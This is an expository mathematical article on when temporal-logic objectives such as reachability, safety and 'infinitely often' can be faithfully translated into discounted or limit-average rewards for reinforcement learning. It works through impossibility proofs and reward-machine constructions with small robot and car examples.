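# Existence of faithful reductions from temporal logic objectives to scalar rewards

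## Logical objectives, rewards and what counts as a faithful reduction

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning how to act by trial and error. An agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm searches for the behaviour that accumulates the most reward. The designer who chooses the rewards usually knows what the whole behaviour should look like (bring the parcel, keep out of the stairwell, come back to charge now and then), but has to translate it into rewards for single steps. Mistakes in this translation are easy to make and hard to spot.

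Temporal logic is a more direct way of stating such a task. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic, or LTL, in 1977 as a language for verifying computer programs, and its formulas describe infinite sequences of events. Some standard exercises in reinforcement learning have very short formulas. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) writes balancing a pole on a cart as "always up", driving a car to the top of a hill as "eventually goal", and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there as "eventually always up".

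Most learning algorithms still work on rewards, so people commonly translate the formula into a reward and run an off-the-shelf algorithm. This is safe only if the behaviour with the highest reward is also the behaviour most likely to satisfy the formula. Whether a translation with this property exists depends on the kind of reward. The difficulty is that the designer has to write the reward without knowing the probabilities that govern the environment.

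### Environments, policies and labels

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states S with an initial state s₀, a finite set of actions A, and transition probabilities P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

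In this example, a delivery robot's world has three states: the hall, the charging dock and the bottom of a stairwell. In the hall, the robot can wait, which keeps it there. It can also take a shortcut, which ends at the dock with probability 0.9 and in the stairwell with probability 0.1, or a detour, which ends at the dock with probability 0.5 and back in the hall otherwise. At the dock, it can park or return to the hall. It cannot leave the stairwell. The support of P is the set of transitions with non-zero probability. Raising the shortcut's probability of ending in the stairwell from 0.1 to 0.2 doesn't change the support, but lowering it to 0 does, because that removes the transition from the hall to the stairwell.

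A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, based on everything that has happened so far. It is memoryless if it depends only on the current state. An MDP and a policy together determine the probability of every finite beginning of a run, which is the product of the probabilities of the choices and transitions along it. These probabilities extend in exactly one way to sets of infinite runs, so an event such as "the robot never falls" has a well-defined probability.

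To connect runs with logic, the designer chooses atomic propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a state, and a labelling function L, which labels each state with the propositions true in it. Here *charger* holds at the dock, *fallen* holds in the stairwell, and neither holds in the hall. Every run produces a sequence of labels. An objective is a set of acceptable label sequences, and a policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that its run produces one of them.

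### LTL and the ω-regular objectives

LTL formulas combine propositions with "not", "and", "or" and a few temporal operators. If w is a label sequence, w[j:] is what remains after dropping its first j entries. In the semantics that Yang and colleagues set out, a proposition a holds on w if it belongs to the first entry. The formula X φ ("next φ") holds on w if φ holds on w[1:]. The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds on w if there is some j ≥ 0 such that ψ holds on w[j:] and φ holds on w[k:] for every k < j. Two abbreviations are common in practice. F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F ¬φ.

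Reachability is the pattern F charger, and safety is the pattern G ¬fallen. Nesting the operators gives G F charger, which means that the robot visits the charger infinitely often, and F G charger, which means that from some moment on it stays there for good. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, use the automata theorists' names for these last two patterns, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. The satisfaction probabilities of five simple robot policies show how far apart the four formulas are:

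| Policy | F charger | G ¬fallen | G F charger | F G charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall for ever | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, then park | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shortcut, return, repeat | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour until docked, then park | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detour until docked, return, repeat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Waiting is perfectly safe but achieves nothing else. A robot that shuttles by the shortcut is certain to fall eventually, because its chance of surviving n trips is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.35 after ten trips and 0.00003 after a hundred.

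A finite prefix of a run can show that F charger is true but never that it is false, and it can show that G ¬fallen is false but never that it is true. No finite prefix can settle G F charger or F G charger. Yang and colleagues call a formula "finitary" if its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps, as with a ∧ X a ("a now and at the next step"). The difficulties with rewards arise for formulas that are not finitary.

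LTL cannot express every property that a finite automaton can recognise. Liu (2016), in *A Short Note on Infinite Union/Intersection of Omega Regular Languages*, recalls Pierre Wolper's classic 1983 result that no LTL formula expresses "p holds at every even moment" while leaving p free at the odd ones. A finite automaton can recognise this property by alternating between two states and checking p in one of them. The ω-regular objectives are all the sets of infinite label sequences that finite automata can recognise, so they include this property as well as every LTL formula. According to *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026), LTL expresses exactly the ω-star-free languages, which are the ω-regular languages that are "counter-free", meaning roughly that recognising them takes no counting of the odd-and-even sort. A reduction that works for all ω-regular objectives therefore works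 for all of LTL, and a proof that a single LTL formula has no faithful reduction rules out a general reduction for either class.

An automaton reading an infinite sequence never reaches the end of its input, so acceptance depends on what recurs. A Büchi automaton accepts if some accepting transition occurs infinitely often. A deterministic Rabin automaton has pairs of state sets (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) and accepts if, for at least one pair, some state of Aᵢ occurs infinitely often and every state of Rᵢ occurs only finitely often. Deterministic Rabin automata recognise every ω-regular objective. Büchi automata need nondeterminism to do so, meaning a free choice between several successor states. This can cause problems in a random environment, because the right choice may depend on events that have not happened yet. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi,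 Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses only Büchi automata that are "good for MDPs", meaning that an agent can make these choices as it goes along without reducing the probability of satisfying the objective. Every ω-regular objective has such an automaton.

### Rewards and what they depend on

A reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition. Let rᵢ be the reward at step i, and let E denote the expectation over the runs of a policy. The two usual ways of aggregating the sequence are

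discounted reward = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ], with 0 < γ < 1,

limit-average reward = lim inf, as t → ∞, of E[ (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t ].

The definition uses the lim inf because the running average of some policies can swing up and down forever. The lim inf is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning. Kazemi and colleagues point out that using it does not lower the optimal value, because in a finite MDP with bounded rewards, some memoryless policy is optimal and its average converges.

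The discounted sum depends mostly on early rewards, while the long-run average is unaffected by any finite number of steps. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, and the first 44 steps contribute 99% of that. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step at the dock. If it arrives after two steps and stays there, its run has a discounted value of 8.1 and an average of 1. If it arrives after 44 steps, the discounted value is less than 0.1, but the average is still 1. A single reward on arrival, with none afterwards, adds to the discounted sum but not to the average.

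A reward function depends only on the current transition, but some objectives also depend on earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, written in LTL as (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p), where p means that the car is at the station. On the road, action a does another lap and action b turns into the station, from which the car returns to the road. All transitions are deterministic. The right action on the road is b before the visit and a after it, so no memoryless policy can succeed. The reward for a lap is also the same before and after the visit, because it depends only on the current transition.

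Reward machines supply the memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) presents them as finite state machines that specify a reward function and expose its structure to the learner. A reward machine has a finite set U of internal states, a starting state u₀, an update rule δᵤ and a reward rule δᵣ. At each step, the reward depends on the internal state and the transition (s, a, s′), and the update rule then sets the next internal state. A reward machine with only one internal state is an ordinary reward function. For the car, three internal states suffice: no visit so far, one visit, and more than one. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at each step while the count is one, and 0 otherwise, the limit average is 1 for every run with exactly one visit, however late, and 0 for every other run.

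In a label-only reward machine (called "abstract" in the literature), both rules receive only the propositions true at the new state. The designer can write such a machine once and use it in any environment with the same propositions. However, the machine cannot distinguish between two states with the same labels, even if one is a corridor and the other a ledge.

### The product MDP and its end components

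Whether a run satisfies an objective depends on both the environment's state and the automaton's, so the product MDP combines them into pairs (s, q), with s from the environment and q from the automaton. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′), where q′ is the automaton's next state on the corresponding label. If the automaton is deterministic, each run of the environment corresponds to exactly one run of the product, and every policy has the same satisfaction probability in both. A memoryless policy on the product becomes a finite-memory policy on the environment, and an optimal policy needs no more memory than this. The car example has two environment states and three automaton states, which give six pairs. Only five are reachable, because the car cannot be in the station with the count at zero.

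An end component is a part of the product in which the system can remain forever, as *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the idea. Formally, it is a set of product states, with at least one permitted action for each, such that no permitted action can lead out of the set and the permitted actions connect every state in the set to every other. An end component is accepting if visiting all of its states infinitely often satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition. For a Rabin automaton, this means that, for some i, the end component contains a state from Aᵢ and none from Rᵢ.

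The car's product has five end components. In three, the car does laps forever, with the count staying at zero, at one, or above one. In the other two, the count is above one and the car keeps returning to the station, with or without laps in between. Only the component where the car does laps with the count at one is accepting.

These components matter because almost every run ends up in one. The result goes back to Luca de Alfaro's work in the 1990s, and Le and colleagues retell the proof. Take a run and collect the state–action pairs that occur in it infinitely often. Suppose one of these pairs has probability ε > 0 of leading outside the collected states. The pair occurs infinitely often, but from some moment on it must never lead outside. The probability of staying inside n times in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero, so such runs have total probability zero. The collected set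 is therefore closed for almost every run. It is also connected, because after some moment the run contains only recurring pairs and so traces a path from any state in the set to any other.

Acceptance depends only on what happens infinitely often, so with probability 1 a run satisfies the objective exactly when the end component it settles into is accepting. Conversely, an agent inside an accepting end component can visit every state there infinitely often, with probability 1, by choosing at random among the permitted actions.

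Maximising the satisfaction probability thus means maximising the probability of reaching an accepting end component. Kazemi and colleagues note that if P is available, graph search can find these components and linear programming can then maximise the probability of reaching them. Which sets are end components depends only on the support of P, while the probability of reaching them also depends on the sizes of the transition probabilities. If the robot's detour had a chance of ending in the stairwell, whether one in a thousand or one in a billion, the loop between hall and dock would no longer be an end component. The satisfaction probability of G F charger for the robot that shuttles by the detour would then drop from 1 to 0.

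### Faithful translations

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the loose idea of a correct translation into definitions. Their learner knows S, A, s₀ and the labelling L. It does not know P, but it has a simulator with two commands: reset() puts the environment back in s₀, and step(a) performs action a and returns the next state, drawn with the true probabilities. A specification translation is a computable function that takes S, A, s₀, L and an objective φ, and returns a new specification φ′, for instance a reward machine with a discount factor, for the same environment. It is optimality-preserving, or faithful, if for every P the environment M = (S, A, s₀, P, L) satisfies

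Π_opt(M, φ′) ⊆ Π_opt(M, φ),

where Π_opt(M, ·) is the set of policies with the highest attainable value.

The most important condition in the definition is "for every P", which means the designer must fix the reward first and it must then work whatever the probabilities are. If the designer knew P, the task would be easy. They could compute an optimal finite-memory policy, build a reward machine that tracks its memory, and give a reward of 1 for each step at which the agent follows the policy. Only that policy's behaviour would collect the full discounted reward. But this reward would already encode the solution, so there would be nothing left to learn.

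The definition requires every reward-optimal policy to be optimal for the objective, so the learner can rely on whichever one it finds. Requiring only the converse would be too weak, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal and would pass while teaching the agent nothing. The definition does not require the converse at all, so a policy can be optimal for the objective without being reward-optimal. For example, if the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step at the dock and policies are compared by limit average, then with the probabilities above, detouring and then parking earns 1. Detouring and shuttling earns 1/3, because the robot spends on average two steps in the hall for each step at the dock. Both policies satisfy F charger with probability 1, and the definition allows the first to earn more.

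The inclusion holds trivially if a specification has no optimal policy, because the set on the left is then empty. This does not happen for reward machines with a single discount factor or a limit average, since both always have optimal policies in a finite MDP.

### Reductions that alter the environment

A translation leaves the environment unchanged. Alur and colleagues define a looser notion, the step-wise sampling-based reduction, which may change the states, actions and transition probabilities as long as the learner can still simulate the result without knowing P. The reduction includes a map f from policies for the new environment to policies for the old one. The reduction is faithful if f maps every optimal policy of the new task to an optimal policy of the old task.

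Each state x of the new environment contains a state β(x) of the original, and the new initial state contains s₀. When the agent takes a new action y in state x, the simulator proceeds as follows:

1. With some probability p, it leaves the original environment alone and moves to a new state x′ that contains the same original state. The numbers q₁(x, y, x′) give the chance of each such move, and p is their sum.
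2. Otherwise it draws an original action a from a distribution α(x, y), calls step(a) and receives an original state s′.
3. It then chooses among the new states that contain s′, with chances proportional to given weights q₂(x, y, a, x′).

The resulting transition probabilities are

P′(x, y, x′) = q₁(x, y, x′) + Σₐ α(x, y)(a) · q₂(x, y, a, x′) · P(β(x), a, β(x′)).

The formula contains the unknown P, but the procedure only needs to call step(a) and use the result. This works only if the designer chooses β, α, q₁ and q₂ without reference to P and, for every s′, the weights q₂ of the new states that contain s′ add up to 1 − p. The chance of making a real move then does not depend on where the move leads. "Step-wise" means that each new transition uses at most one original transition.

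The product with a reward machine is the simplest example. The new states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and an internal state of the machine, and β(s, u) = s. Every step in the product is a real environment step with the action the agent chose, so q₁ is zero, and q₂ puts all its weight on the pair whose second component is the machine's next internal state. The reward is the machine's output, which is now an ordinary reward function because the state includes the machine's memory. The map f turns a policy on pairs into a policy that keeps track of u. It preserves each policy's value under both discounted and limit-average reward, so the reduction is faithful. A learner can therefore treat a reward machine as an ordinary reward on a larger environment and run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning.

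Another construction from the same framework makes real use of q₁. Some reward schemes apply different discount factors in different states, and Alur and colleagues reduce these to a single factor by adding a sink, a state without rewards from which there is no return. If the largest factor is 0.99 and the current state has factor 0.9, the simulator ends the run in the sink with probability 1 − 0.9/0.99 = 1/11. It multiplies the reward for an ordinary transition from that state by 1.1 to make up for the times when the transition does not happen. In expectation, future rewards are then discounted by 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9, as required. Strictly, the definition requires one copy of the sink for each original state. Choosing at random whether to end the run requires no knowledge of P.

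### What separates the cases

How much the designer knows about P matters a great deal, and the definition of a faithful translation assumes they know nothing about it. Knowing the support of P would let the designer identify the end components in advance, and knowing p_min, the smallest non-zero probability, would also limit how rarely a possible event can occur.

Whether a faithful reduction exists also depends on the kind of reward. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward machine is faithful for reachability across all P, whereas a limit-average one is. Even with limit averages, a reward function without memory fails for some ω-regular objectives, and a machine that reads only labels fails for "infinitely often". These results leave open what a machine can do if it has memory and reads full transitions.

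Faithfulness concerns only exactly optimal policies, but after finitely many steps a learner usually has a policy that is only close to optimal. A reduction is robust if any sufficiently near-optimal policy for the reward is also near-optimal for the objective, and faithfulness alone does not ensure this. It also does not provide a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which is a bound on the number of samples, fixed in advance and independent of P, after which the learner has a near-optimal policy with high probability.

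## Reachability cannot be translated into discounted reward

Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 when it first arrives at the dock and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The shortcut is then worth 0.9. The detour, which succeeds with probability 0.5 at each attempt, is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.909. The detour is therefore the better route under this reward, and it is also more likely to reach the dock (probability 1 against 0.9). If each attempt at the detour succeeded with probability 0.4 instead, the detour would be worth only about 0.870. The optimal policy for this reward would then take the shortcut, which ends in the stairwell one time in ten. A designer who doesn't know P can't tell which case applies.

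Another reward or another γ might handle both cases, but Alur and colleagues proved that no choice handles every case.

### The theorem

Let b be a proposition that marks the goal. The theorem concerns the reachability objective F b and has this form:

there exist S, A, s₀ and L such that, for every reward machine R and every γ < 1, there exists P with Π_opt(M, (R, γ)) ⊄ Π_opt(M, F b).

In words, some reward-optimal policy fails to maximise the probability of reaching the goal. The statement would be false if P were quantified before R, because a designer who knows P can reward an optimal policy directly. The theorem holds even for uncomputable translations, since no suitable reward exists for these states and actions. Reductions that alter the environment need a separate argument.

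Reachability is among the simplest objectives with no deadline. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) call it the core task for the ω-regular class, since every objective in the class reduces to reaching the right part of the product MDP.

### A quick action and a slow one

The counterexample has four states: a start, a waiting state, a goal and a dead end. The agent's only choice is at the start, between a quick action and a slow one. The quick action leads to the goal with probability p and to the dead end otherwise. The slow action leads to the waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability q at each step and otherwise stays there. The agent can't leave the goal or the dead end. The version in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, 2023), a doctoral thesis by one of the theorem's authors,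 has a third parameter for the probability that the slow action reaches the waiting state, but the proof sets it to 1.

If q is above 0, the slow action reaches the goal with probability 1, because the chance of still waiting after n attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. The quick action reaches it with probability p. So whenever p < 1 and q > 0, only the slow action is optimal for reachability, however small q is.

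With a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, the discounted values are

quick: p

slow: γq + γ²(1 − q)q + γ³(1 − q)²q + … = γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

For p = 0.9, q = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the quick action has a discounted value of 0.9 and the slow one 0.009/0.109, or about 0.083. The worse policy therefore has almost eleven times the value of the better one. As Palasamudram and colleagues explain, reachability gives every successful run the value 1, while discounting multiplies a run's value by γ for each step of delay. About 90% of the slow action's value comes from runs that succeed within the first 20 attempts, although only 18% of runs succeed that early.

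The slow action has the higher value when

γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)) > p.

The denominator is positive, so this is the same as γq > p − γp(1 − q). Collecting the terms in γ gives γ(p + q − pq) > p, and therefore

γ > p / (p + q(1 − p)).

For p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, the threshold is 0.9/0.901, or about 0.9989. The distance from the threshold to 1 is q(1 − p)/(p + q(1 − p)), which tends to 0 as q does. With p fixed at 0.9, the numbers are:

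| q | Average steps to the goal by the slow action | γ must exceed | Slow action's value at γ = 0.9 | Slow action's value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.9890 | 0.474 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.9989 | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 0.99989 | 0.009 | 0.500 |
| 0.0001 | 10,001 | 0.999989 | 0.0009 | 0.091 |

The quick action has value 0.9 in every row. With γ = 0.999, the reward is right in the first two rows and wrong in the others. With γ = 0.9, it is wrong in every row. Even q = 1 would only produce a tie, because one extra step lowers the value as much as a 10% risk of permanent failure.

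Rewarding the agent for every step at the goal doesn't remove the problem. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial with the same title as the thesis, uses a reward of 1 per step at the goal and sets p to 0.5. The slow action then has the higher value only if γ > 1/(1 + q), the same condition the formula above gives for p = 0.5. The continuing rewards multiply the value of every arrival by the same factor, so they don't change which action is better.

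No finite penalty for the dead end makes the slow action optimal for every success probability p < 1 of the quick action, because the expected penalty approaches 0 as p approaches 1. With p = 0.9, a penalty of 9 reduces the quick action's value to 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, which is below the slow action's 0.083. With p = 0.99, the same penalty leaves the quick action with a value of 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.9, so it is preferred even though it still fails one time in a hundred.

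### The proof

The proof extends this observation to every reward machine. Suppose some machine R with discount factor γ is faithful for all p and q. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which policies are optimal, so we can assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total discounted reward of a run is then at most 1/(1 − γ), and the rewards from step t onwards contribute at most γᵗ/(1 − γ).

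In the environment with p = 1 and q = 0, the quick action goes straight to the goal and the slow action waits forever, so each produces a single run. Let G be the discounted reward of the run that goes to the goal and stays there, and W that of the run that waits forever. Only the quick action satisfies F b, so a faithful reward must have G > W. The gap ε = G − W depends on R and γ but not on P, because G and W are the values of two particular runs.

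Next, choose a horizon t so large that γᵗ/(1 − γ) ≤ ε/2. Let Wₜ be the discounted reward that an agent collects on its way into the waiting state and during its first t steps there. Since W ≥ Wₜ,

G ≥ Wₜ + ε ≥ Wₜ + γᵗ/(1 − γ) + ε/2.

Any run that waits for at least t steps is worth at most Wₜ + γᵗ/(1 − γ). Even if the agent then reaches the goal and collects the maximum reward forever, the run is worth at least ε/2 less than going straight to the goal.

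Now change the probabilities slightly. Choose q above 0 but so small that the chance of leaving the waiting state within t steps, 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ, is at most (ε/8)(1 − γ). Runs that leave this early are worth at most 1/(1 − γ) each, so they add at most ε/8 to the slow action's value. Then choose p below 1 but close enough to it that pG ≥ Wₜ + γᵗ/(1 − γ) + ε/4. This is possible because G exceeds the right-hand side by at least ε/4. Together, these choices give

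value of quick ≥ pG ≥ Wₜ + γᵗ/(1 − γ) + ε/4,

value of slow ≤ Wₜ + γᵗ/(1 − γ) + ε/8.

The quick action's value is higher by at least ε/8, so only a policy that always takes the quick action is reward-optimal. But this policy reaches the goal with probability p < 1, while the slow action reaches it with probability 1. This contradicts the assumption that R is faithful.

For the reward of 1 on arrival with γ = 0.9, G is 1 and W is 0, so ε = 1. The smallest suitable horizon is t = 29. The proof then requires q to be at most about 0.0004 and p to be at least about 0.72. These bounds are conservative, and the exact formula shows that this reward also fails for much larger values of q.

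### More memory does not help

The proof doesn't rely on the reward machine having finitely many states. Alur and colleagues point out that it therefore covers any reward that depends on the complete history, as long as the rewards stay between 0 and 1. Remembering the whole history doesn't help because it contains too little information about q. An agent that has waited for t steps has the same history whether q is 0 or 0.000001, so it must have received the same rewards. By the time the histories differ, discounting has made the remaining rewards too small to matter.

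The bound on the rewards is essential. If the agent first reaches the goal on the transition with discount weight γᵏ, a reward of γ⁻ᵏ cancels the discount exactly. The expected discounted reward then equals the probability of reaching the goal, so the reward is faithful. But this reward grows without limit as k increases, and with γ = 0.9 and k = 100 it is already about 37,600. A reward machine has only finitely many internal states and transitions, so it can't produce infinitely many different rewards.

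The obstacle also follows from continuity. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that a policy's discounted value is a continuous function of the transition probabilities. The slow action's probability of success is discontinuous, jumping from 0 at q = 0 to 1 for every q above 0. A faithful reward would have to value the slow action strictly below the quick one at p = 1 and q = 0, and strictly above it whenever p < 1 and q > 0. This is impossible because if the slow action's value is strictly lower at p = 1 and q = 0, continuity keeps it lower for all p and q close enough to those values.

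The proof compares environments with different supports, which raises the question of whether knowing the support would be enough. It would be in this particular example, because a designer who knew that p < 1 and q > 0 could simply reward the slow action. In general it isn't. Suppose an agent that leaves the waiting state arrives at the goal with probability u and at the dead end otherwise, and that p, q and u all lie strictly between 0 and 1. The support is then always the same, and the slow action is better for reachability exactly when u > p. As q shrinks to 0, though, the slow action's discounted value approaches the value of waiting forever, whatever u is. So for small enough q, the same action has the higher value whether u is slightly above p or slightly below it, and in one of those cases it is the wrong action. (This requires some p at which the quick action is not worth exactly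 as much as waiting forever. If there is no such p, the quick action's value doesn't depend on p at all, and the reward fails for that reason.)

### Safety fails in the same way

Alur and colleagues remark that the proof adapts easily to safety. The same four states are enough if the goal becomes a hazard, the dead end becomes a refuge, and the objective becomes G ¬b, never to enter the hazard. The quick action leads to the hazard with probability p and to the refuge otherwise, while the slow action always leads to the hazard, but late.

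When p = 1 and q = 0, the slow action is always safe and the quick one never is, so a faithful reward must give the slow action the higher value. By the same argument about early rewards, it must still do so if p drops slightly below 1 and q rises slightly above 0. But now the quick action stays safe with probability 1 − p and the slow action with probability 0. With a reward of −1 for entering the hazard and the earlier numbers, the quick action is worth −0.9 and the slow one about −0.083. The reward-optimal policy therefore takes the slow action, which is certain to enter the hazard eventually, and the threshold that γ would have to exceed is the same as before. For example, the slow action could be a robot walking forever along a ledge, with a 1% chance of falling at every step.

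### Why a discount factor close to 1 is not enough

Practitioners often set γ to 0.99 or 0.999 and hope that this is close enough to 1. For any single environment, some γ below 1 is close enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, proved that every finite MDP with a fixed reward function has a "Blackwell discount factor" below 1. Every policy that is optimal for a γ above this factor is also optimal for limit-average reward, and it stays optimal as γ rises further towards 1.

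Their argument builds on a classical one. The discounted value of a memoryless policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two such values is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so their ranking stops changing once γ passes the last of these points. In the quick-or-slow example, the two values cross only once, at p/(p + q(1 − p)), which is the Blackwell discount factor.

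In this result, γ depends on the environment, but a faithful translation has to fix γ before the environment is known. Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive a general upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor, but calculating it requires the MDP's rewards and transition probabilities. Without information about P, no γ below 1 is safe, because a small enough q raises the threshold above it. Several published reward schemes for temporal logic depend on an unknown threshold of this kind.

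The translation is possible if the objective has a deadline. Jothimurugan and colleagues observe that if an objective depends only on the first H steps, a reward of 1 after H steps for success, and 0 otherwise, is faithful. Every success is then discounted equally, so reaching the goal early has no advantage over reaching it late. The difficulty is then choosing H. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, the slow action reaches the goal within 100 steps with probability of only about 0.63, so the quick action is better for that deadline. The slow action becomes better only at H = 231. A smaller q requires a later deadline, and a designer who doesn't know q is no better able to choose H than to choose γ.

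### A two-state machine with limit-average reward

A second theorem from Alur and colleagues shows that reachability and safety both have faithful translations if limit-average reward replaces discounted reward. For reachability, the machine has two internal states, u₀ and u₁. It starts in u₀ and gives a reward of 0 while the target proposition is false. When the proposition first becomes true, the machine moves to u₁ and gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later step, even if the agent leaves the target. For safety, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step before the unsafe proposition first becomes true and 0 from then on.

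The average reward of a run that reaches the target converges to 1, however late it arrives, and that of any other run is 0. The expected average therefore converges to the probability of reaching the target. (If the proposition already holds at the start, every policy is optimal for reachability and the case is trivial.) In the quick-or-slow example, the quick action has value p, and the slow action has value 1 for every q above 0 and value 0 at q = 0. Limit-average reward therefore has the same jump at q = 0 as reachability, which no discounted reward can reproduce. Both machines are label-only. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives this contrast with discounting as its reason for seeking a translation of the whole ω-regular class into limit-average reward.

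The long delays remain, however. After n steps, the slow action's expected average is 1 − (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)/(qn). This average reaches the quick action's 0.9 after about 1,000 steps when q = 0.01, and after about ten million when q is one in a million.

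## Average reward fails without memory or with labels alone

The limit-average machines for reachability and safety need only two internal states and read only labels. A reward function without memory can't express "visit the petrol station exactly once", even when the designer knows the environment completely. A machine with memory that reads only labels can express that task, but no single such machine expresses "infinitely often b" in every environment.

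### One visit leaves no trace in the average

The car from the earlier example can do a lap or turn into the station, and all transitions are deterministic. Its objective, (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p), requires p to be true at exactly one step.

A reward function for this environment assigns x to a lap, y to turning into the station and z to returning to the road. A car that makes one visit and then does laps forever has a long-run average of x. The visit adds nothing to this average, however large y is. A bonus of 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the average after a million steps, and its contribution keeps shrinking toward zero.

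*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves this by contradiction. Suppose some choice of x, y and z were faithful. Some policy is optimal for this reward, and by faithfulness it visits the station exactly once with probability 1. Its average reward is x, so x is the highest attainable value. But a car that does laps forever without visiting the station also averages x, so it is reward-optimal too, although its satisfaction probability is 0.

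| Behaviour | Satisfies the objective | Average without memory | Average with a three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps forever | no | x | 0 |
| One visit, then laps forever | yes | x | 1 |
| Two visits, then laps forever | no | x | 0 |
| Station and back, forever | no | (y + z)/2 | 0 |

If x is larger than (y + z)/2, every policy that eventually settles into laps is optimal, regardless of how many times the car visits the station first. If x is smaller, an optimal policy keeps returning to the station. If the two are equal, all policies have the same average reward.

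Knowing P doesn't help, because this environment has no uncertain transitions. The earlier method, which rewards an optimal policy directly, needs a reward machine because a plain reward function can't track that policy's memory.

The same failure occurs wherever an objective requires memory. Kazemi and colleagues note that under limit-average reward, a reward function always has an optimal policy without memory. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out the same for discounted reward in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. So if every memoryless policy falls short of the best satisfaction probability, some optimal policy for the reward does too. Choosing actions at random doesn't help the car. Even if it turns into the station with probability only 0.01 whenever it is on the road, it will visit infinitely often with probability 1. Every memoryless policy therefore has satisfaction probability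 0, while a policy that remembers the visit achieves 1. With discounting, the reward function has a similar defect, because if the first visit is worth more than two laps, so is the second.

The three-state reward machine described earlier solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the visit count is one. Laps before and after the visit therefore earn different rewards. If the car does ten laps before its only visit, its average reward is 0.989 after 1,000 steps and approaches 1.

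This machine reads only whether p is true, so it is label-only. It also works in every environment, because a policy's expected average reward equals its satisfaction probability.

### Objectives that ignore the beginning

One possible explanation for the petrol-station failure is that the objective depends on a single visit at a definite time, while limit averages ignore any finite stretch of time. This suggests trying prefix-independent objectives, for which removing a finite beginning from a label sequence never changes whether the sequence is acceptable. G F c ("infinitely often c") and F G c ("eventually always c") are prefix-independent, while reachability and "exactly once" are not.

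An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that memoryless rewards fail even for some prefix-independent objectives, though this time the proof relies on P being unknown. The objective is G F c, and the environment has four states. In the start state, the agent has two actions:

- Action a leads with probability p₁ to a state where the agent loops forever and c is true at every step. Otherwise it leads to a dead end where c is never true.
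- Action b keeps the agent in the start state with probability p₂. Otherwise it leads to a relay state, from which the agent returns to the start, and c is true on the way back.

When p₁ and p₂ are both 1, choosing a satisfies the objective with probability 1, and choosing b forever satisfies it with probability 0. A faithful reward function must therefore give more for a step in the c-loop than for a step spent waiting at the start. If both probabilities are slightly lower, the average reward for a stays close to the reward for the c-loop, and the average for b stays close to the reward for waiting, so a still has the higher value. But b now passes through the relay state infinitely often with probability 1, while a satisfies the objective only with probability p₁, so the reward-optimal action is now the wrong one.

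For example, suppose the reward is 1 whenever c is true and 0 otherwise, with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.99. Action a has an average reward of 0.9. Under action b, c is true once every 101 steps on average, so the average reward is about 0.0099. Action a therefore has the higher average reward, even though it satisfies the objective with probability 0.9 and b satisfies it with probability 1.

Limit-average reward could handle reachability because its value can jump when a tiny change in P lets the agent escape from one part of the environment to another and stay there forever. Here, when p₂ drops just below 1, the agent only adds rare excursions to its waiting, so the average barely changes.

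A designer who knew whether p₂ was 1 could write a memoryless reward for this environment. If p₂ is 1, a reward of 1 for each step in the c-loop works. If p₂ is below 1, the agent can satisfy the objective by waiting, so a reward of 1 for each step outside the dead end works. No memoryless reward works for the car, whatever the designer knows. In this environment, memory can also make up for not knowing p₂. A machine with two internal states can start with the first reward and switch to the second once the agent moves to the relay state.

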